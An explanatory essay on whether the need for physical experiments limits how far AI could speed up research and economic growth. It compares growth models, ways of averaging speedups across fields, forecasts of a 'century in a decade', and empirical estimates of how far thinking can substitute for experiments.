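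Potlogea and Ho expected the model's optional frictions to reduce growth more than they did. One makes AI developers invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research. Another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks, which by itself would lower the 2.5-fold ceiling to 1.7-fold. With all three switched on, the modelled world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Around full automation, growth exceeds 30% a year.

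These numbers should be treated with caution. In the default run, the world economy grew by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and the planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the figures. It also warns that the software may fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, and advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see if the result jumps.

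In a review that Epoch AI commissioned, the economist Ben Golub noted that AI may create new tasks for people, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so in the model a surge in drug candidates cannot cause a shortage of trial patients. Golub also doubted that θ would stay the same as AI improved, and thought some of the model's main predictions might not hold if θ changed or differed widely across the economy.

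GATE's 12% growth rate is about four times the usual growth rate of world output. The growth comes from cheap digital labour and better AI, so it does not imply that science also goes four times faster. It could happen even if medical discoveries came no faster than they do today.

### Research sectors that feed one another

Davidson and colleagues include other fields of research in their April 2026 working paper. In their model, research in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, and these can write better software that helps design the next chips. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the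 growth rate itself keeps rising.

A simplified case with two sectors illustrates how such a condition works. Let S be the quality of software and C the quality of chips, with β again standing for how fast ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of S = k × C^b × S^(−β)

growth rate of C = k × S^c × C^(−β)

The exponent b measures how much better chips help software research, and c measures how much better software helps chip research. If either technology stops improving, progress in the other slows down. When both improve, growth accelerates if b × c is greater than β². With b and c both at 1 and β at 0.8, the condition holds (1 against 0.64). If chip designers had to wait for test batches from a factory, and better software therefore helped them only half as much, c would be 0.5. The product would then be 0.5, which is less than 0.64, so growth would not accelerate.

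An experimental bottleneck can stop an explosion only if it weakens a link in the loop. Medicine, for example, could benefit from better software and chips without contributing to either. Its exponents would then not appear in the condition for an explosion, and software and chips might improve explosively while clinical trials went on at nearly their old pace.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and only 5% of research in other sectors. This produces a singularity, where the equations reach infinity, within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Benjamin Jones's model of a single laboratory helps explain why. At θ = −1, cutting the unaccelerated share of spending from 50% to 5% raises the laboratory's ceiling from 4 to 400. A bottleneck that keeps shrinking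 may therefore never limit progress, but the shrinking could stop at steps that need a furnace or a patient.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account, that abundant intelligence may also greatly speed up technology outside AI. The speed of progress outside AI depends on experiments. Trammell's limits on parallel research also matter for a six-year forecast, since chip factories alone take years to build.

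### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones, the growth economist behind the usual idea production function, and Tonetti (2026) reach a much slower forecast. In their model, output requires many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Every task is a "weak link", so output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. Their θ is about −2.3, which means a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's −1 or GATE's −0.65.

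At that value, even perfect AI has small effects at first. Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI did all of today's cognitive work (about a third of the economy by cost) for free and in unlimited amounts. This assumes that the effort on other tasks stays fixed. If the displaced workers and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks, the same formula gives a gain of nearly 80%.

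This model assumes that the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, rather than giving research its own list of tasks. Research therefore uses the same mix of human and machine work as everything else, and machines take it over at the same pace. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. The process is slow because people still do some of the essential tasks, and get better at them by only about 0.5% a year. Experiments count as ordinary output that laboratories buy, so the model makes no distinction between a field full of clinical trials and one with none.

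Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues past trends, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5%.

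The two futures differ mainly in how fast machines take over work. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the flywheel:

strength = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the strength is above one, which happens when the automation rate is above 1.75% a year. The historical rate of 1.7% is just below that threshold and gives a strength of about one. The computer industry's rate of 4% gives a strength of about two.

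This work has a lot in common with the model by Davidson and colleagues, although Bazzichi and colleagues contrast the two. In both models, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. The forecasts differ most in the expected speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario in the version discussed there reaches 13% growth by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

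The historical automation rate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". Their slow forecast depends on this estimate. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

It is also unclear how many past weak links were experiments. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Such decisions are cognitive labour, which AI might take over. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to weak links. An economy-wide θ does not separate the links that consist of thinking from those that consist of waiting for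 cells to grow, a distinction that would help in forecasting science.

### Two ways to average

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall technological progress as an average across fields, so very fast progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. Benjamin Jones argues that slow fields count for more, which is the second half of his "double bottleneck". In one of his examples, people's health depends on many organs, so a cure for every cancer would extend life only a limited amount if heart disease and dementia remained.

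If AI makes one field 100 times faster and another twice as fast, and the two have equal weight, the arithmetic mean of the speedups is 51. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slow field, is 3.9. In Jones's single-field model, with perfect AI and θ at −1, speedups of 100 and 2 correspond to AI leaving 10% and 71% of a field's spending unaffected.

| Weight of the fast field | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
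|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 51 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 90 | 17 |

The choice of mean affects the total speedup more than most disagreements about AI do. If a tenth of the economy speeds up a hundredfold, the arithmetic mean already gives a total above tenfold, while the harmonic mean stays below tenfold until the fast field has about 82% of the weight.

The right mean depends partly on how long the speedup lasts. At any moment, an economy's productivity growth is the arithmetic average of growth in its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. Jones and Tonetti average over tasks done by machines and by people in the same way. When the speedup begins, MacAskill and Moorhouse's method therefore gives the right answer, 51. But the fast field's products soon fall sharply in price. If people don't buy enough more of them to make up for the lower price, the field's share of spending falls,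 and with it the field's weight in the average. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

To see how quickly this can happen, suppose productivity normally grows by 1.25% a year, and AI raises that to 125% in one half of the economy and 2.5% in the other. The halves combine with θ at −1, and workers don't move between them.

| Years after the speedup begins | Fast half's share of spending | Speedup of total productivity growth |
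|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51 |
| 1 | 23% | 24 |
| 2 | 8% | 10 |
| 3 | 2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.2 |

After five years, nearly all spending goes to the slow half, and total output grows little more than twice as fast as it used to. However long the fast half keeps improving, its gains can at most double total output. Even so, this economy makes about 75 years' worth of ordinary progress in its first decade. If workers could move freely from the fast half to the slow half, it would make about 130 years' worth, so a century of progress in a decade is possible even if half the economy goes only twice as fast. But the other half has to go a hundred times faster, and most of the progress comes in the first few years.

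If θ were zero, spending shares would never change and the speedup would stay at 51. So the arithmetic mean requires only that fast fields keep their share of spending, not that they completely replace slow ones.

### Do fast fields keep their share?

Computers are the best test so far. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take the fall as evidence of weak links.

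Computers' share fell only slightly for such a large drop in the price of computing. In the two-field example, the fast field lost more than half of its share in a year. Computers probably kept most of theirs because people found new uses for them. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support this reading. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, and at least 87% of productivity growth in American business since then would have been lost.

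A fast field of research might keep its weight in the same way, by taking over work from slow ones. If AI software could predict how an alloy will crack, for instance, some spending would move from furnaces to computing. But if the software only suggested more alloys to test, furnaces would still limit progress, and the software's weight would fall as it got cheaper. The dispute over averages therefore depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

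### Proofs without laboratories

Some fields are already advancing faster than others. In November 2026 an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

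Neither result needed a laboratory, and no drug has gone from idea to approval in anything like that time. Benjamin Jones's model predicts this order, with pure mathematics far ahead of drug development. But mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train a model on millions of problems. Biology lacks both advantages, so the comparison can't separate the delay caused by experiments from the delay caused by AI being worse at biology.

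A list of famous problems solved doesn't measure how much faster mathematics as a whole is going. Even if we knew the speedup, its effect on overall progress would depend on the weight given to mathematics and the kind of average used. Suppose mathematics had 1% of the weight and went 100 times faster, while every other field stayed the same. The arithmetic mean of the fields' speeds would rise from 1 to 1.99, but the harmonic mean would rise only to 1.01. To have a larger effect, the new mathematics would have to speed up other fields, and in many of those somebody would still have to run experiments.

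## Forecasts of a century in a decade: experiments as a constraint that loosens

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments will slow AI-driven research, but they think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they treat the need for experiments as a reason research will take more thinking, and they expect AI to find ways to reduce the number of experiments needed and to run more of them. The decade they forecast begins soon after AI contributes as much thinking to research as all human scientists do. They write that if results take a few years to appear, the century of progress will start later but still happen.

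### Ten million times the thinking

The calculation uses the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The 620-fold rise in research effort given earlier assumes a large jump on the first day. If effort grows steadily instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level after ten years.

Even their conservative case goes far beyond that. In it, a shortage of electricity stops training runs from growing, but algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, or about 10,000 times over the decade. The computing power for running AI also doubles each year, which adds another factor of 1,000. Together, these multiply research effort by ten million. Productivity rises about 50-fold over the decade, a rise that would take more than 300 years at the ordinary rate. In their aggressive case, where AI also speeds up its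 own improvement, research effort grows by a factor of a hundred trillion.

Solving the equation in yearly steps reproduces these results. Solving it continuously gives a slightly less favourable answer, in which a century of progress takes a 2,700-fold rise in effort and a ten-million-fold rise produces about 280 years. Either way, the conservative case has thousands of times more effort than a century of progress requires, as long as research consists only of thinking.

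### The tenfold penalty

To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They support the extra factor of ten in a note, where they split research effort S into cognitive labour L and a physical part K, made up of manual work and equipment:

S = L^0.7 × K^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes to wages. If K stays fixed, a tenfold rate of progress requires L to jump 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, and then to grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. Together the two changes raise the required L about 12-fold, so a factor of ten is a fair but slightly low summary of the note.

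The figure depends heavily on the exponent of 0.7. Wages pay technicians to feed mice and run machines as well as scientists to think. If the exponent for cognitive labour is 0.5, a 1,000-fold rise in S requires a million-fold rise in L, and the penalty is a thousand. For medicine the exponent might be even lower. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning was enough for 43% of medical scientists' tasks, and 43% of 0.7 is about 0.3. With that exponent, a ten-million-fold rise in cognitive labour would bring medicine about 46 years of progress in a decade, if the other parameters stayed the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a reason for a higher exponent, since AI might take over some work that laboratories now pay for outside the wage bill.

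The conservative case would still hold with a thousandfold penalty. Thinking would then have to increase a million-fold, and the case projects a ten-million-fold increase. AI effort grows fivefold a year in that case, which is enough to make up for a tenfold penalty in about 17 months and a thousandfold penalty in a little over four years.

However, the margin is smaller than the text suggests. When MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their forecast with the 10,000-fold requirement, they give the lower end of AI growth as "ten billion-fold", but the table for their conservative case gives ten million. The ten billion, which also appears in the web edition, looks like a slip, because the factors in the table multiply to ten million and the upper end of the range matches the table. With a penalty of ten, the correction hardly matters, because effort still grows a thousand times more than it has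 to. But with a penalty much above 10,000, the corrected growth would be too small, while the printed figure would be enough for a penalty of up to ten million.

### When thinking cannot outrun the shortage

The formula in the note is a CES function with θ = 0, the case without a ceiling. The next table gives solutions to MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation at other values of θ, with the weight on the physical part still 0.3 and that part held fixed.

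| θ | Years of progress in the decade, with thinking growing ten-million-fold | With unlimited thinking from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 115 | 261 |
| −0.2 | 73 | 112 |
| −0.4 | 37 | 45 |
| −1 | 18 | 18 |

The economists' estimates that Forethought collected run from −1.2 to −0.15. The conservative case brings 91 years of progress at −0.15, the most favourable estimate, and far fewer at −1.2. It therefore falls short of a century across the whole range unless laboratories can run more experiments or get more out of each one.

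MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede the point in another note, about experiments that have to run one after another. They replace the power of S with the logarithm of S, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate, and they leave out "fishing out". Ten million times the effort then gives productivity growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% the note uses as the ordinary rate. They write that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The case looks weaker than that, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Averaged over the ten years, progress is seven times as fast as usual, which gives 70 years' worth. Putting "fishing out" back in lowers that to 38 years. They credit the point to Trammell, who has since built his own model around it.

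### Fewer, cheaper or shorter experiments

The forecast therefore depends on how AI could loosen the constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that fast fields can make up for slow ones, though whether they can depends on the kind of average used. They list five ways AI could loosen the constraint, and these affect experiments differently.

| Way of loosening the constraint | New experiments needed for a result | Cost of each | Duration of each |
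|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing old data | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Simulation | Fewer | Same for those that remain | Same for those that remain |
| Better design | Fewer | Often higher | Same, but the experiments may have to run in sequence |
| Moving people into laboratories | Same | Lower if AI makes workers more productive | Mostly the same |
| Robots | Same | Lower once robots are cheap | Less handling time, same growing and ageing time |

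The first three reduce the number of experiments, and the last two let laboratories run more of them. None of the five makes cells divide faster, so adding people and robots does little to speed up an experiment that is mostly waiting.

Old data can be very powerful when it already contains the answer. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But this estimated 80-fold speedup was in the output of structures, and early drug research did not speed up in the three years after AlphaFold's release. Protein research also had an unusually large and tidy public archive. Few fields have one, and existing data can't replace experiments when the necessary measurements have never been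 made.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in six areas, including biochemistry, materials science, robotics and the social sciences. Robotics is the strongest case, because the mechanics of a moving arm are well understood and AI systems have learned to control robots partly, and sometimes entirely, in simulation. In materials science, simulation would more likely reduce the number of candidates that need physical testing. If a chemist screens 1,000 alloys on a computer and sends the best 20 to the laboratory, physical tests fall 50-fold. But if the laboratory test for slow cracking takes a year, the chemist still waits a year. A simulator that wrongly rejects the best alloy also makes the search worse.

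### How much better can experiments get?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones. Materials scientists have already tested a modest version of this idea in self-driving laboratories, where a program chooses each experiment and a robot carries it out. The program usually fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next recipe. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of how many experiments such programs save. The median saving was sixfold, and it tended to be larger when the recipe had more ingredients or settings to vary.

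Some of the savings were much larger. In a simulated search for better palladium films, a program needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. But most of the studies ran their programs on tables of past results instead of doing new experiments, and they usually compared the programs with choosing recipes at random, which no competent chemist does. Adesiji and colleagues say the real alternative to a self-driving laboratory is people choosing the experiments, but few studies made that comparison. The saving over a good scientist is probably well below sixfold. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar saving over random sampling, with three to six times fewer experiments, depending on how the scientist steers the search.

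If a sixfold saving applied to all physical research from the first day, the conservative case would bring 105 years of progress instead of 73 at θ = −0.2, and 41 instead of 18 at θ = −1. The saving could be larger, because these programs are simple compared with the AI researchers in the forecast, who could read the whole literature before choosing a recipe.

The program uses each result to choose the next experiment, so the experiments must run one after another. Sixty random samples can go into the furnace on the same day, while ten well-chosen ones may need ten days. The laboratory saves materials and furnace space but gets its answer later. Choosing experiments in small batches recovers some of that time but gives up some of the savings.

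Even a well-designed experiment can rule out only so many explanations. A test with two possible outcomes at best halves the number remaining, so picking out one explanation from a million takes at least 20 such tests. That is still far fewer than testing them one at a time would take. Richer measurements and prior knowledge can reduce the number further, but once the experiments are close to ideal, more thinking about design adds little. Forethought similarly argues that progress in AI research on a fixed number of chips would slow down over time once researchers had fully optimised their experiments.

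### The case for needing very few experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that thinking can substitute for experiments so well that the need for data is a much weaker limit than it seems. A very fast thinker could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many unreliable ones in parallel. It could combine several tests into one and do the harder analysis needed to separate the results. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They concede that even very intelligent thinkers must sometimes wait for results.

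Its main example is general relativity. Observations of an eclipse in May 1919 confirmed Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, but careful thinkers could have accepted the theory sooner, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. The site puts the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, but it was under four, since Einstein published the finished theory in late 1915. An eight-year wait would have to start from his 1911 prediction, which gave only half the right amount of bending. Observations made before he corrected it would have counted against him.

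The example shows that old data can be enough to choose between two theories. Physics is a favourable case, since a few equations cover every planet and astronomers had been measuring Mercury for a long time. A drug's side effects do not follow from a few known laws in the same way.

If Anyone Builds It also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. The whole project went only 1.15 times as fast as planned, but if more than half of the genome took two years and the rest took eleven, the mapping went at least 5.5 times as fast in the last two years as before. However, the site attributes this to improved methods and equipment, which fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes for better tools more closely than the idea that thinking can replace experiments.

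Space probes are the most practical of its examples. Programmers test constantly because a test takes almost no time or money, while engineers building a probe check everything beforehand and pack in as many instruments as they can. So people do think harder when experiments become expensive, but the example gives no estimate of how much further a superhuman thinker could take this.

### Robots that build robots

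AI may be able to supply more experiments, even if it cannot do without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people whose thinking is no longer in demand to move into laboratories first, with AI directing them, and robots to take over later. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how fast physical work of all kinds could grow in this way, over three stages.

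In the first, AI directs human workers. Sensors and cameras let it advise each worker in real time and reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses that workers become twice as productive, that better management triples output, and that former office workers double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these give a 12-fold increase, which Forethought rounds to tenfold. A laboratory would have more and better technicians, but they would also need microscopes and incubators, which have to come from the same factories as everything else.

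In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought estimates that their number would double in about a year, against six years for the most recent doubling. It gets there in two ways:

- American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice their yearly output. If they used all of that output to build more factories, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
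- A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive, especially when companies build them in a hurry, which stretches the time to between one and two years. Savings on human planners and engineers bring it back to about one.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Forethought thinks their number might double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. For that to happen, the machines have to become easier to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls below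 a week after about six years. If it takes five doublings instead, that happens after about ten years, at the end of the decade. Past products became cheaper partly because engineers learned from making them, so this forecast of more physical capacity already assumes a great deal of physical trial and error.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the one-year figure for the second stage with much better data. Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. But growth would start slowly, because today's economy has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Overall production would take several years to double,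 and electricity generation about four. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also look at how long factories take to build and where the components would come from.

The slow start matters because, as Forethought concedes early in its note, some kinds of technology may not speed up until physical industry has begun to expand, since they lack the infrastructure for running experiments. The table shows how much depends on the date. It again uses the conservative case, with a weight of 0.3 on the physical part, and assumes that laboratories grow in step with the rest of industry.

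| θ | Years of progress if physical capacity stays fixed | If it doubles every year from the fourth year | If it doubles every year from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | 202 | 217 |
| −0.2 | 73 | 141 | 178 |
| −1 | 18 | 62 | 109 |

If θ is zero, physical growth hardly matters, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade does not depend on it. If θ is −1, physical growth matters more than anything else, and a three-year delay reduces progress by 47 years. If θ is −0.2, which is inside the range of economists' estimates, a century of progress in a decade is not achievable with today's laboratories but is easily achievable at Binder's growth rate, even after a slow start.

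For fields with long serial time, the figures in the middle and right-hand columns are too high, because they are calculated as if doubling a laboratory's equipment doubled the physical input.

### How hard are the technologies?

All of these forecasts measure progress in years or in output, without naming what researchers would have to invent. Epoch AI criticises this in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), arguing that forecasters have put much effort into how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard it is to develop particular technologies, such as nanotechnology or a spacecraft that travels near the speed of light. Some people nonetheless expect both within a year or two of AI research being automated. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove fast doubling is physically possible, but considers the analogy weak evidence about what AI could build.

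It proposes a three-step method. A researcher picks one technology and defines it concretely, states what the AI can do (how many copies, how fast, with what physical tools), and then estimates how long development would take or what resources it would need. Varying the assumptions about the AI shows which ones matter. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too, so nobody has to predict exactly how a superintelligence would think.

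Epoch AI gives examples of this kind of reasoning succeeding, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it hand-picked these examples, and they show only that engineers can recognise a workable design in advance. Many rockets failed in the 41 years between Tsiolkovsky's calculation and the first to reach space, and forecasters of AI-accelerated science need to estimate how long that kind of delay will last.

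Epoch AI could name only one public analysis as an example, Binder's work on energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour. The panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. The system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it, compared with about a year for today's solar panels. It could double in ten days to a month, allowing for the factories and transport delays.

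This is careful work on the first of Epoch AI's steps, and it is informative about how fast a finished design could spread. It does not estimate how long AI would take to finish the design, because Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" at the outset, and those decades include the time for experiments. For example, one of the batteries' catalysts has to last a year, but researchers have so far shown that it works only for hundreds of hours. A full test would take a year, and three failed versions in a row would take three years, unless researchers tested many versions at once or found a faster ageing test that they trusted. Binder's way around this wait is to use simpler catalysts and accept that the batteries return about 50% of the energy put into them instead of 55%. Epoch AI wants somebody to answer questions such as whether most technologies have a fallback that sacrifices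 so little performance.

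## What is known about replacing experiments with thinking

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, a decade brings 171 years of progress if θ is 0 and 18 years if it is −1. No study could have measured θ under the conditions they forecast, because the amount of thinking has never grown ten-million-fold while laboratories stayed the same. The available estimates come from much smaller changes in factories, teams of scientists and a few AI companies.

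Economists usually report an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far buyers switch from one input to another when prices change. It converts to the bottleneck parameter by

θ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machines. If σ is 0.7, firms use about 7% more machines per worker, and labour's share of total costs still rises. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more, and labour's share falls. A σ of one corresponds to θ = 0, and any σ below one implies a ceiling.

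### Factories and research teams

The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. They used factory-level data to compare places with higher and lower wages. Their figure gives a θ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights on the two inputs, a ceiling of about 6.

Factory work is very different from research. Wages differ between American towns by a modest percentage, not by a factor of a thousand. Extra labour in a factory also mostly means more people to operate the machines, and if a manager hires more machinists for the same lathes, some of the machinists will soon stand idle. But a scientist with more time and the same laboratory can at least think harder about what to test next.

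In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones scored scientists and inventors by how often others cited their work, then looked for the kind of average of team members' scores that best predicted citations to their joint papers and patents. In the median field it was close to the harmonic mean, or θ of about −1, so the weaker members of a team mattered most. Jones writes that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they analysed. In the 2019 paper, he and Ahmadpoor claimed only that it was below one, and a θ between zero and one puts no ceiling on output.

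Ahmadpoor and Jones found that a brilliant co-author cannot fully make up for a weak one. They varied the people but not the equipment, so their result doesn't show whether a brilliant experimenter could get the same results with half as many mice. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines. He may be right, but his θ of −1 for AI in research is based on that analogy rather than measured directly.

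### Four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff over that time, so they could measure how strongly the companies responded:

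ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(pay / price of compute)

The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That gives a θ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. As computing got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that pay fell as a share of their research spending.

The second version of the estimate assumes that an experiment is useful only when it is close in size to the company's largest model, so it measures the experimental input as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Training runs grew so quickly that each "near-frontier" experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as firms do when they cannot replace an input whose price is rising. Adding the size of training runs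 to the regression lowered σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu treat the result as roughly zero, which means that thinking cannot replace near-frontier experiments at all.

| What counts as the input alongside thinking | σ | θ | Ceiling with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.6 | None |
| Compute, adjusted for better software | 0.89 | −0.12 | About 270 |
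| Near-frontier experiments | About 0 | Minus infinity | 1 |

The middle row is a rough correction to the first version. It assumes that better algorithms double what a company gets out of each chip every eight months. Under that assumption, experiments became cheaper even faster than chips did, so the companies' response to the falling price looks weaker.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed σ. But the second version has a serious data problem, because they had no record of how much compute each company used for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. Using the wrong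 ratio would matter little if the true ratio never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The error bars are also wide enough that, with the larger standard error, the second version is compatible with a σ of about 0.7, the same as in manufacturing. Taken literally, its central estimate means that extra thinking adds nothing without more frontier experiments. That is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' calculation that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by late 2026.

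### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, apparently the same five whose answers Kokotajlo and Lifland used for *AI 2027*. The researchers considered a scenario in which thirty AI copies of each colleague, thinking thirty times as fast, supply 900 times the cognitive labour. Compute for experiments only keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips of their own.

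The table gives each researcher's estimate for the shortest period they discussed. The last column shows the θ at which an equal-weight CES function would produce the same speedup of AI progress from 900 times the labour.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time with the AI copies | Speedup | θ implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | −0.6 |
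| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | −0.6 |

The answers cover the range of economists' estimates and extend beyond it. They also varied with the amount of progress considered. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup for the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold for ten years' worth. Researcher 5 expected a threefold speedup for the first three years' worth and a five- to tenfold speedup for ten years' worth.

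A typical answer of about five implies a θ of −0.4, which matches the value for manufacturing. But the question was about AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to get a figure for software alone, and a tenfold speedup of software progress implies a θ of about −0.2. If the copies also duplicated some of one another's work, they added less thinking than assumed, and θ would be closer to zero. The interviews are therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute about θ, depending on a correction that nobody has measured.

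Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queueing for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. Another listed many possible improvements to architecture, data and training methods, but said each would still need compute to test.

People disagreed about how much more they could learn from the same compute. One person thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much they could improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could help a lot. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small runs need little compute, and the time it takes to write the code often limits them, but some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback works with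 GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

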